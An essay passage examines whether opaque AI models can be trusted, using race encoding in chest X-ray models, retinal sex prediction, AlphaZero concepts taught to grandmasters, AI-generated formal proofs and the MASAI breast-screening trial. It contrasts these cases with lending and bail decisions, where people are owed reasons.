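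They could shrink the gaps with training methods that discourage a model from encoding group membership or give more weight to groups on which it performs badly. But the improvement often didn't carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and characteristic, models that were fairer on the Boston data tended to be less fair elsewhere. A hospital that buys a model therefore cannot rely on a fairness test done at another hospital.

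### Encoding race and using it

These correlations do not prove that the models use race to diagnose. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a model may encode a characteristic without using it. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in disease models as in a network trained on everyday photographs. If learning to diagnose had taught the disease models to exploit race, they would probably contain more.

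To test for use, researchers remove the information and see whether the diagnoses get worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with 230,697 X-rays and six existing networks, four of them trained on everyday images, one on biomedical images and one on chest X-rays. Let x be the list of internal numbers for one image, and let a be 1 for a Black patient and 0 for a White one. They fitted the best linear prediction x̂(a) of those numbers from race and subtracted it:

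x̃ = x − x̂(a)

With two groups, this removes all or nearly all of the difference between the group averages. They then trained one simple disease classifier on x and another on x̃. The drop in AUC from the first to the second shows how much the diagnosis relied on what they had removed.

Race was easy to recover, with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing it lowered the AUC for disease by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.77, but removing it lowered the AUC for disease by 0.018, twelve times as much. So how strongly a network encodes something is a poor guide to how much a diagnosis depends on it.

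The subtraction removes only information that a linear model can detect. Afterwards, a small neural network could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91, so a more complex diagnostic model might still use it. Kim and colleagues also tried a nonlinear removal method on five characteristics, and race and sex again mattered least.

A large drop in accuracy would also be inconclusive. Glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, is more common in old age, and ageing changes the part of the eye where doctors look for it. If removing information about age makes a model worse at finding glaucoma, the model may have been treating old-looking eyes as diseased, which would be unfair to healthy old people. Or the removal may have also erased real signs of disease that resemble ageing. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) separates these explanations by pairing each sick patient with a healthy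 one of similar age and, where there are enough patients, the same sex. Within the pairs, age no longer helps to predict who is sick, so if removing it still lowers accuracy, the model was losing real signs of disease.

In one small collection of eye photographs, removing age and sex lowered the models' AUC by up to 0.09. The drop was no longer detectable after Sharma matched the patients by age, so the models had been using age as a shortcut. Sharma did not test race, but the same design should work for it wherever hospitals record it.

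### Unequal errors without any use of race

A model that makes no use of race can still give unequal results for different racial groups. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the AUC for disease differed by 0.071 on average between the racial groups with the best and worst results, and by 0.070 after they removed race. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the groups in how common the diseases are and how they look on an X-ray, and partly to chance in the smaller groups.

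Removing demographic information has sometimes had a larger effect. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased information about age, sex and race together from two networks. In one, the underdiagnosis gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 0.095 to 0.044, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change. In the other network, the Black-White gap hardly changed.

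These studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. The AUC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, but a hospital also has to choose a threshold, the score above which it treats a patient as possibly ill. Suppose a model gives every patient in one group a score 0.2 higher than it gives similar patients in another group. It still ranks patients equally well within each group, so the two AUCs are the same. But if the hospital uses a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the model will flag more healthy people in the first group and miss more sick people in the second.

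Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, none of the models ranked patients significantly better in one racial group than in another. The tests could have missed smaller differences in ranking, since in Boston they could typically detect only AUC gaps above about 0.08. False alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford. The typical gap between the groups with the most and the fewest false alarms was 12 per 100 X-rays without the disease in Boston and 6 per 100 at Stanford. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed diseases, so having fewer was not simply an advantage.

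The pattern was the same when the team trained networks on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, and even when a network's weights were random. They suggest that hospitals examine the threshold before anyone retrains a model. According to the team, Lotter's study found that setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis. This does not require knowing a patient's race. A separate threshold for each racial group would address the gap more directly, but the hospital would have to use race openly to make the error rates more equal.

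## Retinal photographs, chess and mathematical proofs: turning a model's findings into human understanding

The researchers who discovered that neural networks can predict patients' race from X-rays never identified the cue. In some other fields, people can now state or use part of what a model found. How much they understand, and how much it matters that they don't understand the rest, differs considerably between retinal photographs, chess and mathematics.

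### Telling sex from a photograph of the eye

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They cannot tell from the photograph whether the patient is a man or a woman. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) gives the network's AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, as 0.97, and notes that nobody had yet replicated the result. Later networks came fairly close. The 2024 review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes one that Korot and colleagues trained on 175,825 photographs. It had an AUC of 0.93 and correctly identified the sex of 86.5% of patients, or 78.6% when they tested it on photographs from another source.

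Poplin and colleagues tried to find the cue with heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. This narrows the search, but a heat map gives only a location, so it doesn't show whether the disc's size, colour, shape or some other property matters.

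Starting from what doctors already knew, Yamashita and colleagues took about 40 measurements of the retina and compared men with women. Several measurements differed, and together they predicted sex with 77.9% accuracy. In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) object that with 40 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about two will look significant by chance alone, and Yamashita's team had not corrected for that. They add that a network may not use the features that doctors would think of measuring.

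Delavari and colleagues therefore took their hypotheses from a network and then tested them as if the network had never existed:

1. They trained a network to tell sex from 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes. They left out diseased eyes because some diseases are more common in one sex.
2. They studied heat maps and similar tools, and listed every difference between male and female eyes that these seemed to suggest. They measured each one in 100 new photographs and kept those that differed between the sexes.
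3. They tested the remaining hypotheses again on 400 more photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests.

The second step is deliberately lenient so that it doesn't discard subtle differences, and the third is strict. Nobody has to trust the heat maps, which other researchers have called a "false hope", because measurements of real eyes will normally show when a hint is wrong.

Five differences passed. In men, the area around the optic disc is darker. The network of blood vessels has more branches, more nodes (the points where branches join) and a greater total length, and vessels cover more of the upper temple-side quarter of the retina.

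All five differences are small. The largest is in the number of nodes, where the averages for men and women are about 0.3 standard deviations apart (d = 0.299). If the measurements follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man has more nodes than a randomly chosen woman about 58% of the time. Two of the five differences only just reached statistical significance at the 5% level. All 500 photographs used in the tests came from one hospital in Vancouver.

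Before publishing the work in *PNAS Nexus* later in 2023, the team added a test in which they taught ophthalmologists to look for the new features. The doctors did no better than chance at telling male eyes from female ones before the training, and significantly better afterwards.

So people can now state, measure and teach part of a pattern that was uninterpretable, though it isn't clear how large a part. The tests show that men's and women's eyes differ in these five ways, but they don't show that the network relies on any of them. To find that out, someone would have to remove the features from the photographs and test the network again, as Kim and colleagues did with race in X-ray models. The differences also remain nonintuitive, because nobody has explained why men's retinal vessels branch more.

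Even so, a named feature is much more useful than a heat map to anyone who wants to check a decision. If researchers could name the cues for race in X-rays, a hospital could measure them in its own patients' X-rays and find out whether a diagnostic model makes more mistakes where the cues are strong.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and became far stronger than any person. Its neural network estimates who is winning in a position and which moves are promising, and a search procedure uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), later published in *PNAS*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues set out to find ideas in the network that people do not have and teach them to grandmasters.

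The team defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another and that helps the other solve a task. They looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, both from late in its training, preferred different moves. Such positions probably involve something the program learned late. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it explored and rejected.

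Let z be the list of numbers that a position produces in one of the network's inner layers. In the layer the team mostly used, there are 16,384 of them. A concept is a list v of the same length, and v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. The computer looks for a v that satisfies

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t,

where z⁺ₜ comes from the chosen line after t moves and z⁻ₜ from a rejected one. For plans that aim to prevent something, the inequality goes the other way. Many lists would satisfy this, so the computer picks one that is not all zeros but has the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most of its entries at zero. The team first tried the method on ideas that already have names, such as the presence of a particular piece, and it often needed as few as ten examples.

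Most lists found this way are useless for teaching, either because they fit only one position or because people already know the idea. The team applied two filters.

- Teachability: they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. As a comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
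- Novelty: they collected 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games between strong human players. They then checked whether they could reconstruct v more accurately from the patterns of internal numbers in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both. The novelty filter has a weakness because human games show only what people have played, not everything they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but seldom get the chance to use it.

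Four grandmasters took part. Three had ratings between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best players in the world. Each grandmaster first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words. The paper gives the scores as percentages, from which the numbers of puzzles can be calculated.

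| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more forward square, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king weaker, which makes up for the time the detour seems to waste. In one continuation, this allows White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still stand better. The grandmaster called the move "clever" after seeing the analysis. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept beforehand, and then solved two of the four new ones.

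Another concept involved playing for space while a pawn behind. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed it in a later one. Schut and colleagues suspect that habits interfere. People learn to control the centre, bring out their pieces and get the king to safety, while AlphaZero departs from these principles whenever the position allows. The players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more familiar one.

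All four players improved, but the experiment was small and had no control group, and the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before. The puzzles before and after were different, so the later ones may have been easier. A more serious problem is that the players could have picked up AlphaZero's general style, or learned to distrust the obvious move, without learning any particular concept. The team had ruled this out for the early version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. That standard is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero is much stronger than the players, but it would be a poor one in lending or medicine, where the question is often whether the model is right.

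### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, but the concepts still have no names. Schut and colleagues could describe them only by their links to ideas that players already name, such as space or recapturing a piece. They acknowledge that communicating knowledge found only in machines may need new language, and say they avoided the problem by relying on the grandmasters' talent for generalising from positions, a talent that loan applicants can't be expected to have for credit models.

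Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, and her co-authors Hewitt and Geirhos argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people should invent words for concepts that models use and human language lacks. They think humans and machines divide up the world differently, so an explanation that uses only existing words will often describe the nearest human concept instead of the one the model uses. A useful new word has to be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to be precise.

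They tried this with language models. One new word let them control the length of a model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. But people already understand length and variety, so these examples show how to give a model more exact instructions and are weaker evidence that people can learn an unfamiliar concept from a model.

A new word would help most with patterns that people can recognise but cannot yet discuss. Doctors who share a name for a faint texture in a scan can compare cases, disagree about whether it is present and test what it predicts. A new word helps less when the rule is already readable. The lender whose rule rewards radish purchases could invent a word for customers who buy them, but this would not explain why they repay their loans. The word might even do harm, because people can mistake a coincidence for a trait once it has a name.

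### Proofs that a computer can check

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. The models found the proof on October 18, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day. OpenAI published both versions on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

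A mathematical proof normally leaves out steps that an expert can fill in, but a formal proof, such as one written in Lean, includes every step. Each line must be an accepted starting point or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. For instance, a rule allows the conclusion "7 is odd" from "every prime above 2 is odd" and "7 is a prime above 2". The program that checks the proof only confirms that the lines have the right form, which doesn't require understanding what a prime is. It can check millions of lines, and neither fatigue nor the author's reputation affects the result.

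Mathematicians had good reason to want this even before AI systems began to prove theorems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how Harald Helfgott announced in 2013 that he had proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the corrected argument grew to more than 500 pages. A computer verified it in November 2026. The same month, the company Axiom Math used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof tens of thousands of pages long that no single person had fully understood. The company found 96 errors in 47 published papers in the process, all minor and correctable.

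In that case, mathematicians had already accepted a result that nobody understood as a whole, trusting it because many specialists had each understood a part. A formal check can replace that trust as far as correctness goes, and AI has made such checks much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November they could do it in 30 hours.

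A person who understands the subject still has to check that the statement written in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written, so if a definition is slightly wrong, it may correctly certify a different theorem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) raises this point about an earlier and larger release, in which OpenAI published results on 372 open problems on October 6, with complete Lean certificates for 42% of them. Comparing a statement with its Lean version can be delicate, but it is far less work than following the proof. By October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

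### What mathematicians want besides correctness

Mathematicians do not seem to doubt that the results matter. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said of one of the October 6 proofs, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal" (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026). Their complaints are mostly about what does or does not accompany a proof.

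Yuen makes this complaint in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, about a proof in his own field. The text covers routine preparation at length, then introduces the key idea deep in the fourth section as though it were obvious. When a human author writes like this, Yuen suspects the author has something to hide. He notes that there is a Lean proof, "but that doesn't give me any understanding". He can be sure the theorem is true without knowing why, or whether the same trick would work elsewhere.

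In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argues on practical grounds for keeping human understanding at the centre of the work. He has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all the October 6 papers, they could use them to do new things, some of practical value. He adds that this argument fails for anyone who is happy to let AI models do the understanding and applying too. Hooker and Hooker's imaginary Newton is in a similar position to the mathematicians, but he also lacks a proof.

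Until recently, a single custom covered both correctness and understanding. As *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) by AGMAI, an advisory group of nine mathematicians, describes it, people who publish a paper should understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. They also travel to give talks and answer colleagues' questions. A person can now prompt a model and receive a proof without being able to do any of this. AGMAI asked the profession how AI companies should release their results and received more than 600 replies. It wants new customs that still include human understanding, and it asks the companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. OpenAI published its 372 results a week later.

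Disputes over credit had already strained relations. In September OpenAI announced that it had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, using about 10,000 AI agents at a cost of millions of dollars. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related questions with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had learned of an approach from their work and rushed to pursue it. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (2026) reported that 24 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, wrote a letter of objection. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says the advisory group grew out of OpenAI's response to a public protest, but stresses that its members take no money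 from the company and are free to criticise it.

Mathematicians disagree about how far to take such objections. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October 6 release and said that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson thinks that AI companies should behave better but finds this sentence absurd. He compares it to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan, a self-taught mathematician, who had requested all his identities.

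New customs for explaining models' proofs are taking shape. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper to explain it, according to OpenAI. For the October 26 results, OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups to work out what the proofs mean. Explanation thus becomes a separate job that someone has to do after the theorem is certain.

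Universities have mostly rewarded mathematicians for proving things first, so they now have to decide how much that work is worth. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October recommended adjusting academic incentives as the relative value of different kinds of work changes. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) also calls for new forms of publication that include exposition, and for credit to people who take part in large collaborations. It treats formal proof as a supplement to existing practice, with experts in each subject guiding the construction of the shared Lean libraries.

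### Why nobody can certify a prediction about a person in the same way

A proof contains all the evidence for its theorem. If each step follows from the ones before, the theorem is true, however strange the proof is and whether a person or a machine produced it. Readers can check a step without knowing why it is there, so mathematicians can accept a proof and still spend years trying to understand it.

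Suppose a lender's network gives an applicant a 30% chance of default. A computer can certify that the network's weights and her data produce that number. It may also be able to prove more general facts about the network, such as that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, or that changing the entry for race never changes the result. Some of these theorems are useful, although the X-ray studies show that it can mean little that a model ignores the race field. But no theorem about the network can settle whether the applicant will repay, which is what the lender wants to know. The prediction depends on her resembling earlier borrowers in the ways that matter, and she may not, even if every old record is accurate and every calculation is correct.

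The lender can test how the network performs over many people. If 1,000 applicants are each given a 30% risk of default and 300 of them default, the score is accurate for the group, but it doesn't distinguish those 300 from the 700 who repay. If the lender rejects all 1,000, it will never find out which of them would have repaid, or notice if the true default rate falls to 20%. Medical trials can avoid some of this by comparing what happens to patients with and without a model, but they too can only show an average benefit, and can't show that the model is right about a given patient.

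Unlike a theorem, a model's test record can also stop being reliable. X-ray models that were fairer at one hospital were often no fairer at another. Knowing why a pattern holds helps people judge when it will stop holding, as it helped doctors with asthma and pneumonia. In mathematics, understanding a proof helps people find the next one, but the theorem is true whether or not anyone understands the proof. For predictions about people, understanding why the pattern holds is part of the evidence that a prediction applies to a particular case.

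One could object that nobody can certify human predictions either. A loan officer who turns someone down on a hunch has no proof, and may have a worse record than the network. If only accuracy matters, that is a good reason to prefer the network. But an officer who has to give a reason, such as too many job changes, gives the applicant something to dispute. She can show that the record is wrong, or that she changed jobs because two employers went bankrupt. If the reason is an uninterpretable pattern, she cannot tell which of her circumstances would rebut it.

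Certainty about the outcome also wouldn't settle whether the decision was fair. Mathematicians only have to ask whether a proof's conclusion follows from its steps, but a lender also has to ask whether radishes are a relevant ground for the decision, because the applicant loses something if they aren't.

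## Breast-cancer screening judged by trial results instead of explanations

A randomised trial can show whether patients do better on average when doctors use a model, and perhaps that is all anyone needs to know. Breast-cancer screening is a good test of this idea because Swedish researchers tried a model in a trial of more than 100,000 women, then waited two years to see which cancers the screening had missed.

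### How the MASAI trial worked

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Two radiologists normally read each one, but breast radiologists are in short supply. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether software could safely take over part of the reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, describe how a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, the reading went as follows:

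1. A commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had set the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but had instructions to turn on the marks only after they had read the picture themselves.
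4. The radiologists decided which women to call back for further tests. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, they were to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The program gives no grounds for its rating beyond the marks and a score for each marked spot, and its code is a trade secret. About 92% of the women in this group had one reader instead of two because of a score that nobody could explain to them.

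### More cancers found, with fewer readings

The first results covered what the radiologists found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, which add interval cancers. These are cancers that screening failed to catch and doctors diagnosed before the next round, and they tend to be aggressive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports how many there were.

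| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, the radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and only seven more women had a false alarm. The increase in cancers found is too large to put down to chance (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%).

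The result for interval cancers is less clear. Before the trial, the team decided that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% above normal. The rate was 0.88 times the normal one (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the method narrowly passed. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University's announcement nevertheless leads with the 12% drop, though an expert panel describes it as nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

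Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, or 338/(338 + 82) in the AI group. Detecting a tumour raises sensitivity even if the tumour grows so slowly that it would never have harmed the woman. Finding such tumours is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to needless treatment. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, perhaps at a worse stage, but some might never have caused harm.

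The types of cancer are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the effect on either is unknown.

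MASAI also did not test the program on its own. Radiologists called back only 38.9% of the women whose mammograms the program rated in the top 1%, and Hernström and colleagues attribute the low number of false alarms to the doctors' freedom to overrule it.

### Acting on a risk that doctors did not see

MRI scans pick up more tumours than mammograms, but Gudmundsson (2026) notes in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* that they take too many resources to offer to everyone. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, which used a model called AISmartDensity to look for women at high risk among those whose mammograms radiologists had read as negative. The researchers then compared MRI with no MRI in 1,315 of these women.

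They counted a failure of early detection if a woman had an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres, or a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Over 27 months, early detection failed for 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it.

The program selected everyone in the trial, so the result doesn't show that it selects better than another method would. An earlier trial, DENSE, offered MRI to women with very dense breast tissue. The scans prevented 4.1 interval cancers per 1,000 women in that trial, compared with 19.4 in ScreenTrustMRI. That suggests the program selects well, but the trials may have differed in other ways. A woman the program selects still has a good reason to accept the scan, even if no doctor can point to anything wrong in her mammogram.

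### The case for trusting results

The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always worked like this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of how it works. Evidence that patients do better on these drugs justifies their use. A convincing mechanism can even mislead doctors. In the 1980s they knew that heart-attack patients with extra heartbeats died more often, so they gave these patients drugs that suppress such beats. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs.

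Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar view in 2021, using a theory of knowledge called reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. People trusted their eyes long before anyone understood vision. For a medical model, the signs of reliability include thorough testing, a record of success and the judgement of experts in the field. If this is right, the lender whose model gives radish buyers higher scores can know that they are more likely to repay without knowing why. But Durán and Jongsma don't think a justified belief is enough to decide what to do. A doctor who rightly trusts a diagnosis still has to work out with the patient which treatment makes sense.

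Some philosophers also see a double standard in demanding explanations from machines. People often misjudge their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. A judge may list the factors behind a sentence without being able to say why she gave each the weight she did, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility. People also sometimes accept empty explanations. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to let someone go ahead of them at a photocopier if the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, though this worked only for small requests. On this view, how much explanation we demand should depend on the stakes, and the explanation of a machine's decision should only have to include the kind of reasons a person would give, such as the main factors and how much each counted.

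This is a good argument against requiring a full view of a model's internal calculations, since nobody requires a scan of a judge's brain. It is a weaker argument for doing without reasons. A judge's stated reason commits her even if it is not what moved her. Lawyers can ask why she did not apply it in the next case, and a higher court can reject it if the law forbids it.

### Which decisions need grounds

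Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks a decision needs explaining when it can harm someone, whoever or whatever makes it. He thinks people in the debate ask for explanations of the wrong thing. People expect a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she started dancing. A model's classification of a mole as malignant does not need an explanation, because the only consequence is a biopsy, and dermatologists themselves find it hard to describe what a malignant mole looks like. If a bank's model flags a card payment as suspicious, the customer can confirm that she made it.

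Robbins thinks a lender, by contrast, owes grounds for refusing a loan and should therefore not leave that decision to an opaque model. He doesn't think a model that explains itself would help either, because checking the explanation requires already knowing which grounds for refusal are acceptable. A lender that knows this can write those grounds into an ordinary program and has no need for machine learning.

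The catch does not hold in every case. A lender may know that income, debts and missed payments are acceptable grounds without knowing how much each should count, and a model can learn the weights from old loans. Robbins's argument is strongest against models that search for new grounds, which are also the models likely to produce rules based on seemingly irrelevant things such as radishes.

The safety of the tools he calls harmless also depends on how people use them. He describes a program that listens to emergency calls and recognises cardiac arrest in 93% of cases, against 73% for human operators. He argues that it can't do harm, since a case it misses would have gone no better without it, but he concedes in a footnote that operators may come to assume that nothing is wrong when the program gives no alert.

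### What a good average leaves open

Some women may do worse under a method that is better on average. In MASAI, radiologists with AI support found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the control group. This could be chance, and the trial was too small to tell. False alarms were more common with AI support among women aged 60 and over. Chest X-ray models make more mistakes for some racial groups. Nobody can check whether this program does too, because Swedish clinics don't routinely record race or ethnicity.

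An average is also little help in deciding how much to risk on a single prediction. In ScreenTrustMRI, about 97% of the high-risk women who had no MRI did not go on to have a cancer that was found late. By the trial's figures, about 47 women need a scan to prevent one such case. Scanning that many women may be reasonable, but removing a breast from each of them for the same benefit would be terrible.

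London's comparison with drugs is limited because software, unlike aspirin, changes from year to year. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1, which gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The new version looks better, but it would send different women to a second reader, so the trial's results don't automatically apply to it. They may not apply to other X-ray machines either, since all the images in MASAI came from one manufacturer's equipment.

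A model can also get worse without any update if the patients or the hospital's routines change. Sánchez describes a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Its AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and routine use had not revealed the problem.

Using AI can also change how well doctors perform. According to Sánchez, experiments have found that readers become much less accurate when an AI suggestion is wrong, and that even doctors trained in AI follow bad advice. In one colonoscopy study, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI, and in 22.4% of those they examined without it afterwards. Sánchez warns that this evidence comes from single studies or weak designs. But if the effect is real, a trial that recruits for 20 months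 could easily miss it. This matters because MASAI's success depended partly on doctors being able to overrule the program.

So evidence of reliability has to be renewed, much as airlines keep inspecting aircraft that have passed their tests. Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports a new trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

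### Patients who want reasons

In screening, a patient who asks for a reason can usually get one. The model's score only affects how carefully people look at her images. A radiologist can show her the spot that needs another look, and the biopsy that follows gives a result that doesn't depend on the model.

The ethics authority had waived written consent, but the invitation letters mentioned the trial. Only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening declined to take part. The low number may reflect trust, or many women may not have read the letters closely.

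Reasons matter more when the right choice depends on what the patient values. Suppose a model recommends that a woman have surgery now instead of waiting. Even if a trial shows that women who follow such advice live longer on average, she can't learn from it whether the advice reflects another illness she has, or whether it would change if she cared more about the next two years than the next twenty.

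### Why trials settle less about bail, credit and benefits

The MASAI researchers could count both kinds of mistake. If radiologists called back a healthy woman, further tests showed that she didn't have cancer, and if they sent home a woman with cancer, the cancer registry usually recorded her diagnosis within two years. A lender can count the borrowers who default, but not the applicants it refused who would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

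Say a lender's model accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of them default. The lender can't tell which of these two situations it is in:

| | If 30 of the 300 refused would have defaulted | If 150 of the 300 refused would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults the lender sees | 35 of 700 | 35 of 700 |
| Good borrowers refused | 270 | 150 |
| Share of all would-be defaulters refused (sensitivity) | 30/65, or 46% | 150/185, or 81% |

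The visible record is the same in both. The refused applicants can't easily correct it because, as Robbins suggests, it's hard to know that a particular refusal was a mistake.

A lender could find out whether the people its model would refuse would repay by granting loans to a random sample of them. A court can hardly release defendants at random, but it can randomly choose which judges see a risk score, then compare how many people each group of judges detains and how many of those released are rearrested. Such a trial would be well worth running, but arrest is a less reliable measure of reoffending than a biopsy is of cancer, because it depends on where the police patrol as well as on what the person did.

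The bigger difference is who benefits. A woman who goes for screening doesn't know whether she has cancer, so a better reading method improves her own chances, and she could reasonably agree to it in advance based on its average results. An accurate forecast that keeps a defendant in jail benefits other people but not him, so he can fairly ask what about him justifies keeping him there.

Credit is an intermediate case. Applicants have no right to a loan, but they do have a right not to be refused one because of their race or sex. A low default rate doesn't show that the lender has respected that right.

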